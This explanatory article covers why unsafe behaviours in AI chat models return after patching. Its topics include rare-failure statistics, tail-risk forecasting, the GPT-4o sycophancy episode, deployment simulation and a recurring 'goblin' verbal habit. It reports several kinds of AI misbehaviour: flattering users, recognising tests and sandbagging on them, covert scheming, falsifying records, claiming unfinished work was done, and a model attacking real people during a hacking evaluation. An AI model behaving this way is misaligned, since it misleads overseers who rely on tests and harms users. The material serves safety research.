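# Why unsafe AI behaviours return after they are patched

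## What is a patch to an AI model, and what counts as a behaviour coming back?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on language models that have been further trained to hold conversations. Developers sometimes discover only after release that a model does something they did not intend, and they respond with a patch. A patch is any change made after release that is meant to stop a specific behaviour, whether by retraining the model, adding a filter or adding a standing instruction. Users and researchers then report some of the same behaviours again, either when prompts are worded differently or in the next model. Whether such a report means the patch failed depends on what the developer changed.

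Suppose a parent asks a chat model how much fever syrup to give a two-year-old, and the model replies with a figure from memory. Even a slightly wrong figure can harm a child that young, so the developer wants the model to stop giving this kind of advice. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, contains an instruction for a similar case. Claude is to look up the product's label and, if it cannot find the label, give no number and point the parent to the printed dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. Opus 5 already had a successor by then, so Anthropic was still revising the instructions for a superseded model.

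### How developers make a chat model

Developers start with pretraining, in which they feed billions or trillions of examples of text and other material to a neural network, a very large web of numerical connections. Whenever the network predicts wrongly, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model that can continue almost any text. Its training text will have included dosing charts, package leaflets and muddled forum posts about syrup, and it can imitate all of them.

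Fine-tuning comes next. It trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps. The company first trains the base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to a prompt, reward signals rate the responses, and the algorithm changes the model's weights to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and how much each signal counts affects the model's resulting behaviour.

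Refusal training applies the same two tools to harmful requests. Developers train the model on examples of declining and reward it when it declines. A developer could treat the syrup question similarly, using a few thousand questions from parents paired with answers that refer them to the label.

No one ever writes down the rule the model follows when it answers. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." The weights that produce the syrup answer also produce recipes, contracts and poems.

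This is why researchers separate what a model normally does from its capability, meaning what it can do under some prompt or after light further training. A model that sends every parent to the pharmacist may still give a dose when asked for a short story about a nurse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes the same gap in a commercial product. The two have identical weights, but the public gets Fable 5, which has extra safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while a few vetted partners get Mythos 5 without them. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 to measure underlying capability and Fable 5 to see what the public would encounter.

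### What surrounds the model

The parent with the syrup is using a whole system, and the model's weights are only one part of it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. When a question arrives, the software puts a system prompt before it, which contains instructions for the whole conversation. A safety classifier, which is a separate, smaller model, may read the question or the answer and block anything it flags as harmful. Later, the company searches conversations for patterns of misuse. Anthropic also lists access controls, which limit who can use a model.

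Developers stack these layers because each one sometimes fails. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one behaviour, from universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole class of harmful requests.

### Where a patch can go

The system prompt is the quickest layer to change. One Friday in April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering and agreeable. It updated the system prompt late that Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. A system-prompt instruction about syrup could go live as fast as the Sunday change, but only in products that use that prompt. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that updates to the prompt for its own apps do not apply to the API,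 the interface through which other companies build on Claude. A pharmacy chain's assistant built on the same model through the API would behave as before.

Inside the app, though, the instruction precedes every conversation, including those unrelated to medicine. Two studies of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, measured how such additions affect other tasks. In *AutoSaddler* (2026), patches that changed only text instructions repaired 58% of their targets, about as many as patches to executable code, but the code patches broke previously working tasks less often, by 9 percentage points. *Trace2Skill* (2026) followed an agent through ten rounds of added instructions. One round fixed 57 failing tasks and broke 21 working ones, while another fixed 26 and broke 46. The patches had not targeted the tasks they broke. Both studies tested agents on set tasks, so the figures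 may not carry over to chat, but an added instruction can still affect unrelated conversations there.

A safety classifier takes longer. Anthropic trained a new one for Fable 5 in under three weeks in June 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes several weeks spent rewriting the rules that guide another. A classifier doesn't change the model's weights and can only sort what passes through it, so it can let bad answers through or block good ones. A strict syrup filter would block doses the model gave from memory, but it would also block a correct reading of the label. With monitoring, staff can start looking for a new pattern almost at once, but they find it only after the parent has read the answer.

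Retraining has a wider effect, because the app and the API use the same weights. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, or about one every two or three months, each with new post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning). Changing the pretraining data requires a new model. Retraining can also make other behaviour worse. *Beyond Learning* (2026) describes a familiar problem in which a new version does worse on tasks that the old one handled reliably, even though its average scores improve.

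Developers therefore tend to make a quick surface patch first and retrain later. Breunig (2025) inferred this cycle from changes in Claude's published prompts, where short "hot-fixes" were added and then removed when the next model came out. Anthropic's account of Fable 5 supports the inference. The company found that the model had become worse in some discussions of suicide and self-harm, dealt with most of the problem by updating its app's system prompt, and said it was working on the training of future releases.

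### Why the word "patch" can mislead

The word "patch" comes from software. A programmer might trace a security hole to a missing length check, add the check and ship the corrected file. The fault was in a specific place in the code, and it is gone from every computer that installs the update. Software faults do return, so careful teams keep a test for each one they have repaired, but a programmer can read the corrected lines and reason about every input that will pass through them.

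Nobody can yet do that with a large model's weights. Retraining makes some responses less likely across a wide and only partly known range of inputs, and the developer checks the result by trying prompts. Anthropic says in a footnote that software vulnerabilities are, in general, easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. The syrup rule in the Opus 5 prompt is about as exact as a plain-language patch can be, but the model still has to identify which questions it covers.

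How useful it is to check a patch depends on the prompt distribution, which is the mix of inputs a model receives and how common each kind is. Testers' inputs have a different mix from the public's. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, and some of them will ask about syrup in ways no tester thought of.

### Four things that look like a return

Sometimes the patch never covered the prompt. Anthropic's medicine rule applies only when the person explicitly says that the medicine is for a child. It doesn't cover a parent who types only a product name and a weight of 11 kilograms, and it might not cover a clinic's request to fill in the dosing column of a spreadsheet. If the model then gives a dose from memory, it would have done the same on the day of the patch. A jailbreak deliberately exploits the same kind of gap.

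If the model answered the original question safely after the patch but now answers the same question, word for word, unsafely, something has undone the fix. The developer may have fine-tuned the model to give fuller and more direct answers, making it more likely to give a number than refer the user to the pharmacist. Or someone may have deleted the instruction, believing the model no longer needed it.

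The original cause can also affect a new model. If the developer patched the syrup answers with an instruction but left the training examples and rewards as they were, a successor trained on the same material will learn the habit again, even if the patch still works on the old model. Something similar happened with GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), its training began before the company found the reward that had led its models to mention goblins oddly often.

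Lastly, the count can move while the model stays the same. Developers measure a misbehaviour rate: how often a defined bad behaviour occurs, for instance per 100,000 assistant turns, where a turn is one reply. Suppose that one reply in 1,000 concerns children's medicine, and that the patched model still gives a remembered dose in 2% of those. The misbehaviour rate is

(100,000 × 1/1,000) × 0.02 = 2 per 100,000 turns.

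If a bad winter triples the number of questions about feverish toddlers, the rate rises to 6. The effect is strongest when a behaviour is concentrated in a small share of use. For example, OpenAI found that one optional personality setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

Chance adds to this. Suppose the true rate stays at 2 per 100,000 turns and the developer examines 100,000 randomly chosen turns each month. If the cases are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. About one month in seven will then show no cases, and about one in nineteen will show five or more. A company that saw none in May and five in June could report that the behaviour had been fixed and then come back, even though the true rate had not changed.

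A developer can tell these situations apart by saving the prompts that first exposed the behaviour and running them many times on each version. Failures only on new wordings suggest that the patch didn't cover them. If an updated version of the patched model fails on the saved prompts, the update is the likely cause. If a separately trained successor fails on them, the likely cause is the data and rewards it shares with the earlier model. A steady failure rate on the saved prompts, alongside a rising number of failures in production, suggests a change in usage or chance.

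Outsiders can seldom run this comparison. Claude's prompt once contained an instruction to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Anthropic dropped it with Opus 4.7 in April 2026. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) presumed that the new model no longer had the habit. By September, the prompt for Fable 5.1 contained a longer version of the instruction. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) guessed that the habit was hard to train out or that somebody reported it too late. The instruction could also have returned because a fix was undone, because the model inherited the cause of the habit, or because many people complained about a habit that had never quite gone away.

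### How often is "often"?

People who follow AI models commonly say that patched behaviours often come back. Testing this claim requires counting patches as well as returns. Returns are much easier to count because users can screenshot a behaviour that comes back. Lasting fixes are harder to count because they give users nothing to capture, and developers rarely report that an old problem is still absent.

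Breunig came across one such silent success almost by accident. The prompt for Claude 3.7 included several hot-fixes, one of which made the model count letters step by step. The prompt for Claude 4 had none of them, yet when Breunig asked the new model how many R's there are in "strawberry", a question many earlier models had answered wrongly, it answered correctly. Breunig concluded that Anthropic had almost certainly moved the fixes into training. One question to one model is weak evidence, but few outsiders have looked for more, and there is little material to search. According to Willison, as of April 2026 Anthropic was the only major laboratory that published the system prompts of its chat products. For current models it publishes one version of the core prompt, which some chats use when web search is off.

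## Why do tests before release miss behaviours that users then find?

Before a release, developers typically try a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts for each risk they have in mind. The public then sends it millions or billions of messages. Tests can miss a behaviour because it is too rare to appear in them, because nobody was looking for it, or because the model acts differently when it detects a test. Developers test patches in the same ways, so these gaps also limit what they can know about a fix.

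### Rare behaviours in small samples

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p each time someone uses it, and a tester makes n independent trials. All n trials come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A behaviour that occurs once in a million uses has about a 1% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 test trials. After release, it would appear about 100 times in 100 million uses, a number that a popular chat product can reach within days.

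The tester needs roughly 3/p trials, here three million, to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure even once. A test with no failures is therefore weak evidence. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence), which would mean 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. This also applies to testing a patch. If a developer puts the saved syrup question to the patched model 10,000 times and it never gives a dose from memory, the developer has ruled out only failure rates above about 0.03%, and only for that wording.

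The formula treats every use as equally risky, but some questions are far more likely than others to cause a failure. A model also picks each piece of text partly at random, so it can refuse a question many times and then answer it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the differences in risk between questions to forecast failures that had not yet appeared in a test set.

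A question's elicitation probability is the chance that a single answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. If a model refuses a question 998 times in 1,000 and complies twice, the elicitation probability is about 0.002. A single trial would almost certainly make that question look safe. Repeated trials show how likely the model is to fail on it.

The forecast uses only the riskiest questions. Each elicitation probability p becomes a score,

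ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. In the statistics of extremes, which engineers use for things like record floods, the highest values in large samples tend to follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues argue that these scores follow the Gumbel pattern. The score that only one question in n reaches then grows in a straight line with the logarithm of n:

ψ(n) = c + d log n.

They fit c and d to the ten highest scores in the test set, extend the line to a larger n, and turn the result back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

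Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a score of −2.0, which is an elicitation probability of 0.06%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a score of −1.6, which is 0.7%. Each tenfold increase in the number of questions adds 0.4, so the score reaches −0.8 for the riskiest question in 100,000, a probability of nearly 11%. A developer who had never seen the model fail should then expect some user to find a question that elicits the behaviour about one time in nine.

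To test the method, the team had a Claude model without refusal training write 100,000 questions about making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast results for sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with measured values. The forecast for the riskiest question was within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000. The average error was still about fiftyfold, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very inaccurate. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of about 250-fold. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they reassure the developer.

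Small risks also add up across questions. If 500,000 people each ask a question with a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance that at least one of them gets a harmful answer is over 99%. Jones and colleagues found in their data that the total risk could be high even though an attacker could not rely on any single question to get a harmful answer.

The researchers also tested their forecasts on behaviour that nobody was deliberately provoking. They wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a role, such as sales, business or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of how likely the model was to make a bad choice under the worst system prompt were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for forecasts using the bell curve. The team acknowledges that a model may answer multiple-choice questions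 differently from how it behaves in open-ended use.

A more serious limit is that the test and forecast questions came from the same source, so the experiments only show what happens when there are more questions of the same kind. They don't cover attackers who change their questions after seeing what fails, or ordinary users who find new uses. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because sampling real answers thousands of times takes a lot of compute. In a smaller check with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

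Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made this sampling cheaper. They create an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal signals while it writes, a technique called activation steering. The unsafe version gives harmful answers often. They then count each harmful answer only in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

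estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ (probability under the original ÷ probability under the unsafe version),

where k is the number of sampled answers and the sum runs over the harmful ones. Suppose 250 of 500 answers are harmful, and the original model was 5,000 times less likely than the unsafe version to write each of them. The estimate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling with 500 tries would miss a behaviour that rare 95% of the time. In the experiments, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It needs access to the weights, so developers can use it on their own models but outsiders can use it only on open ones.

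The same team showed how much a test can miss when it tries each request only once. They gave 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five fairly small, safety-trained open models. They compared one answer per request, generated by always choosing the most likely next piece of text, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
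|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge decided which answers were harmful. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of the requests that a model always answered safely as failures. Olmo failed on only 17.9% of requests, so this judge was probably much more accurate than that. Unless it made far more mistakes on the other models' answers, most of the failures for Llama-3.1-8B are real.

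Wording mattered even more than the number of tries. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each of 309 requests 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. Some paraphrases changed the risk of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated risk rose from about one in a million to about one in five. A developer who had tested only the original wording, however many times, would have learned almost nothing about the risk from the paraphrase.

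When the team split all 7,725 paraphrases at random, estimates from 30% of them accurately predicted the worst risks in the other 70%. This was an easy test, because most requests in the larger group would have had a similarly worded one in the smaller group. The result does suggest that developers should spread their trials over many wordings, though they still have to decide which behaviour to score.

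### Behaviours that nobody measured

That decision failed with the sycophantic GPT-4o of April 2025. The sycophancy was common enough for OpenAI to judge it unacceptable within two days of the full release, so running more of the same tests would not have helped.

OpenAI later listed the checks it had run. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff also talked to the model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety tests focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, but also covered answers to high-stakes questions about topics like suicide and health. OpenAI monitored hallucination (confident false statements) and deception too, but mainly to track progress rather than to block a launch. Finally, it ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new model and comparing their reactions with other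 users'.

None of OpenAI's launch tests for GPT-4o measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The automated results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave their impressions too little weight against the favourable results and released it.

The favourable A/B test results also shared a weakness with the training, because both relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had added these ratings as a new reward signal, so a model that had learned to win approval would score well on them in the test. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, and that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show the problem in enough detail. Users may also give a flattering answer a thumbs-up at the time,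 whatever it later leads them to do. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI also combined several changes in the update, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately could not have revealed this combined effect.

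OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but someone has to build a test for a written rule before developers can check whether a model follows it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model "that so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

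After restoring the old model, OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Its tests had not been updated to reflect this change in prompts. OpenAI started adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when the metrics look good. It also said it might let volunteers try some models early.

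Adding a test after each surprise helps with that particular behaviour, but the tests tend to become a collection of old failures that developers then train models to pass. OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, use such a collection, made of real prompts that had previously caused trouble. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the share of unsafe answers to the prompts about non-violent crime fell from 7.7% to zero. In real use, the rate of such answers fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 turns.

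### Models that recognise tests

Adding more tests helps less if a model can tell them apart from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work, each in a fresh conversation, and asked whether they came from real use or from a test. The tests included coding problems, mathematics questions and scenarios that tempt a model to deceive. GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9–100% of the test records as tests, depending on the type of test, but only 5.38% of real conversations.

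Most of the clues the model cited were crude, such as exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called "solution.py". Its mistakes on real conversations mostly involved users who were informally testing it or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about tests while working, so the team also searched the model's written reasoning. In the tests of deception and cheating, 1.2–26.8% of samples contained explicit reasoning that someone was testing the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), compared with 0.018% in real use. The team also counted metagaming, meaning any reasoning about how someone might score or monitor the work, which appeared in 62–76% of samples from those tests and 0.12% of real conversations.

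Models' habit of considering whether they are being tested seems to come partly from training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI studied o3, an earlier reasoning model, during a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities. The share of alignment-test samples in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although training at this stage included no alignment tests. A model that works out how its answers will be scored can earn more reward, and this habit can then carry over to safety tests.

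A model that behaves well only under observation would make the results of safety tests look better than they should, including tests of a fix. OpenAI trained versions of o3 to read and reason about a rule against scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Covert actions in the tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the company warned that a growing ability to recognise tests might have distorted the result. One scenario in the metagaming study tempts the model to falsify records. In that scenario, later training cut bad actions from 95.2% to 0.7% and metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the test.

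A model that recognises a test may deliberately underperform on it. In one scenario, the model found out that a high score would have unwelcome consequences, such as losing some of its abilities. Between capability training and release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples, and deliberate underperformance from 1.7% to 10.8%.

It remains unclear how much awareness of being tested changes the behaviour of the newest models. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discussed the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had examined internal signals as well as written text, and concluded that awareness of a test had shaped some substantive choice in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objected that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far this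 changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers don't know how much to adjust the test results.

Developers can also miss real warnings if they dismiss bad behaviour in a test because the model seemed to know it was being tested. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even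 if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Much of this evidence comes from reading what models write as they reason, and that may get harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, finding few remarks about tests will be less reassuring.

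### Replaying real conversations before release

Deployment simulation tries to deal with missing tests and recognisable tests together. The developer takes real conversations with an older model and has the new one write the next reply. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. The developer draws a random sample of recent conversations, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a user's message.
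2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. For each known or newly found misbehaviour, the developer fixes a set of grading instructions. A model uses them to grade the replies, and the share that it flags becomes the forecast for real use.
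5. After release, the same grader examines real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the forecast with the result.

In the syrup case, the sample would contain parents' actual questions, with their typing errors and half-remembered product names. The developer would not have to invent questions, and the real ones would contain few signs that the model was being tested.

The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool use. The sample covered only people who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It left out business customers, developers using the API, and any conversation with an attached file.

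Researchers tested whether simulation and OpenAI's collection of difficult prompts could predict if a misbehaviour would become more or less common in each new release. Among misbehaviours whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), against 7 of 13 (54%) for the difficult prompts. The comparison is this small because the collection covers only some of the misbehaviours. The methods disagreed in five cases, and simulation was right in all five. Three of those concerned extremist content, where no model had given an unsafe answer to any of the difficult prompts, so the collection showed no change even though the real rate had changed.

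The forecasts of actual rates were also informative, with a median error of a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the forecast was 10 per 100,000 turns, for example, the actual rate might be 15 or just under 7. The audit would also have caught calculator hacking, the only new kind of misbehaviour the team knew of in these releases, before users encountered it. But the team ran the audit in hindsight, and one fairly common behaviour is weak evidence about what else it would find.

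Simulation largely solved the problem of models recognising tests, at least for GPT-5.2, the model in the study. It labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. A more capable model might still notice differences that GPT-5.2 missed.

### Where simulation falls short

In one comparison, on GPT-5.4, simulation's average score was no better than that of the simplest possible forecast, which is that every misbehaviour stays as common as it was with the previous model (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues had predicted, before looking at the results, that simulation would beat this forecast. Simulation was better for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours.

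Many rates had hardly changed between the two models, which makes "no change" a good guess. Simulation was more accurate than that guess in 8 of the 11 cases where rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where they changed less. But a developer learns which rates have changed only after the release. The 92% figure has the same limitation, because the team could identify the cases it covers only after seeing the real numbers. Before a launch, a forecast that some misbehaviour will triple could be correct or could be an error in the simulation.

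Some of those errors were large. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was 21 times as common as forecast. To find the cause, the team replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's own release with GPT-5.4 itself, so any difference from its real record had to come from the simulation. They concluded that the largest errors came mostly from imperfect copies of the product's software and tools. They estimate that with a perfect copy, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

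The team also revised its GPT-5.4 forecasts. It registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The team later found mistakes in the figures for both simpler methods. Correcting them weakened the case for simulation, although it still beat the difficult prompts on estimated rates (p = 0.047). The team reported all of this, but the evidence is weaker than it would be from forecasts registered before release and never changed.

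The audit can also miss rare behaviours. With about 700,000 conversations, it could reliably find a new misbehaviour only if the misbehaviour occurred in at least 0.003% of replies. At that rate, the misbehaviour would appear about 20 times in the sample, and the team assumed that the audit would detect anything that appeared at least 10 times. A behaviour just below this rate would occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion replies. For misbehaviours that developers already track, OpenAI puts the detection limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happened once in ten million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

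Developers could replay risky conversations more often and then correct for the uneven sample, as Williams and colleagues suggest. Angell's team does something similar with unsafe versions of a model. OpenAI describes a related tool, LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to select the most useful data for safety tests. Developers still need people who try to provoke the rarest and most serious failures.

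Samples of past conversations can't include uses that haven't begun yet. A new model, a new tool, a news event or the start of the school year may each bring new uses. If parents begin photographing medicine bottles because the new model reads labels well, last month's typed questions won't show how it handles a blurred photograph. The experiments covered successive models in one series, and the team warns against treating them as evidence about larger jumps in capability. The team also found that misbehaviour rates often changed more during a single release than between releases, which suggests using the most recent conversations available. However, system prompts also changed during those periods, which makes the finding hard to interpret.

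Agents raise a further difficulty because their next step depends on files, websites and other programs that may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to prevent. The team therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI employees. They gave this simulator the original record, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to some network services. A separate model then tried to pick out the real record from a pair. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked this extra material, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

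### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers cannot replay a company's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether public conversations can be used instead. The researchers, both at OpenAI, used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT models. They had recent models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the misbehaviour rates with OpenAI's private figures.

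WildChat gave better results than the age of its data would suggest. In the main study by Williams and colleagues, estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for rough comparisons but too weak to settle whether a particular fix has worked.

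WildChat was least accurate on misbehaviour involving tools and longer tasks, such as a model claiming to have finished work it had not done. Errors for six such categories were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also ran WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that writes artificial scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour, and the WildChat results ranked them in almost the same order as Petri did. A model's behaviour in ordinary chats may partly indicate how it behaves when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults such as making things up, in which case neither ranking would help much in predicting rare and serious failures. The researchers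 are unsure which explanation is right.

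## Do behaviours fixed after release come back?

At least one behaviour clearly came back after it was fixed. OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins. The company reduced it in March 2026, but the next model, released in April, had it again. Although this habit was harmless, few harmful behaviours have such a full public record. Most other cases are missing part of that record, often the fix itself.

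### The goblins

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1. Users were complaining that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both in the check. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not look especially alarming, and the company's account mentions no fix at that point, so the further rise with GPT-5.4 in March was the growth of an untreated habit.

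The creatures may have started appearing well before GPT-5.1, and before anyone counted them. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reported that some users had been noticing them for at least a year by the time OpenAI explained them.

By March some users were complaining of goblins in "almost every conversation", and a second investigation found where most of them came from. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, each with its own system prompt. The one called Nerdy told the model to be playful with language and to avoid taking itself too seriously. This was the setting behind 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Per response, that is about 78 times as many mentions as in the rest of ChatGPT:

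(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78.

If the model had simply picked up a fashion from the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

The prompt explained only part of this, since a model can be playful without mentioning goblins. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with the creature words and some without. One reward signal, meant to encourage the playful Nerdy style, stood out because it tended to score the answers with goblins or gremlins higher in 76.2% of the datasets, though nobody had decided to reward those words.

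OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. For example, if the rate with the prompt rose from 240 to 720 per 100,000 answers, the rate without it might have risen from 3 to 9. A rate of 9 is still low enough for one personality to account for most mentions, but it applies to almost everything ChatGPT writes. The model uses the same weights with and without the prompt, so a reward given in one setting can change its behaviour in the other.

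The evidence for this transfer is that the two rates rose together, but something else in training could have raised both. Training a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward would have tested this directly, but OpenAI's account doesn't describe such a test. The audit of the rewards still makes the company's explanation the most likely one.

Reused training data then strengthened the habit. A model writes many practice answers during reinforcement learning, and developers use some of them as examples for later fine-tuning. Some of the rewarded answers mentioned goblins. Fine-tuning on them made the model more likely to use the word, so its next practice answers could mention goblins more often, and some of those answers could also become fine-tuning examples. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5, it found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres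 and pigeons had also become verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

In mid-March OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures less often. The drop is little evidence about the model's weights, because losing the setting would by itself have cut the total by about two-thirds if Nerdy's users had moved to other settings and nothing else had changed. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered out training examples containing creature words, but those changes could only affect later training. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, but it still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had.

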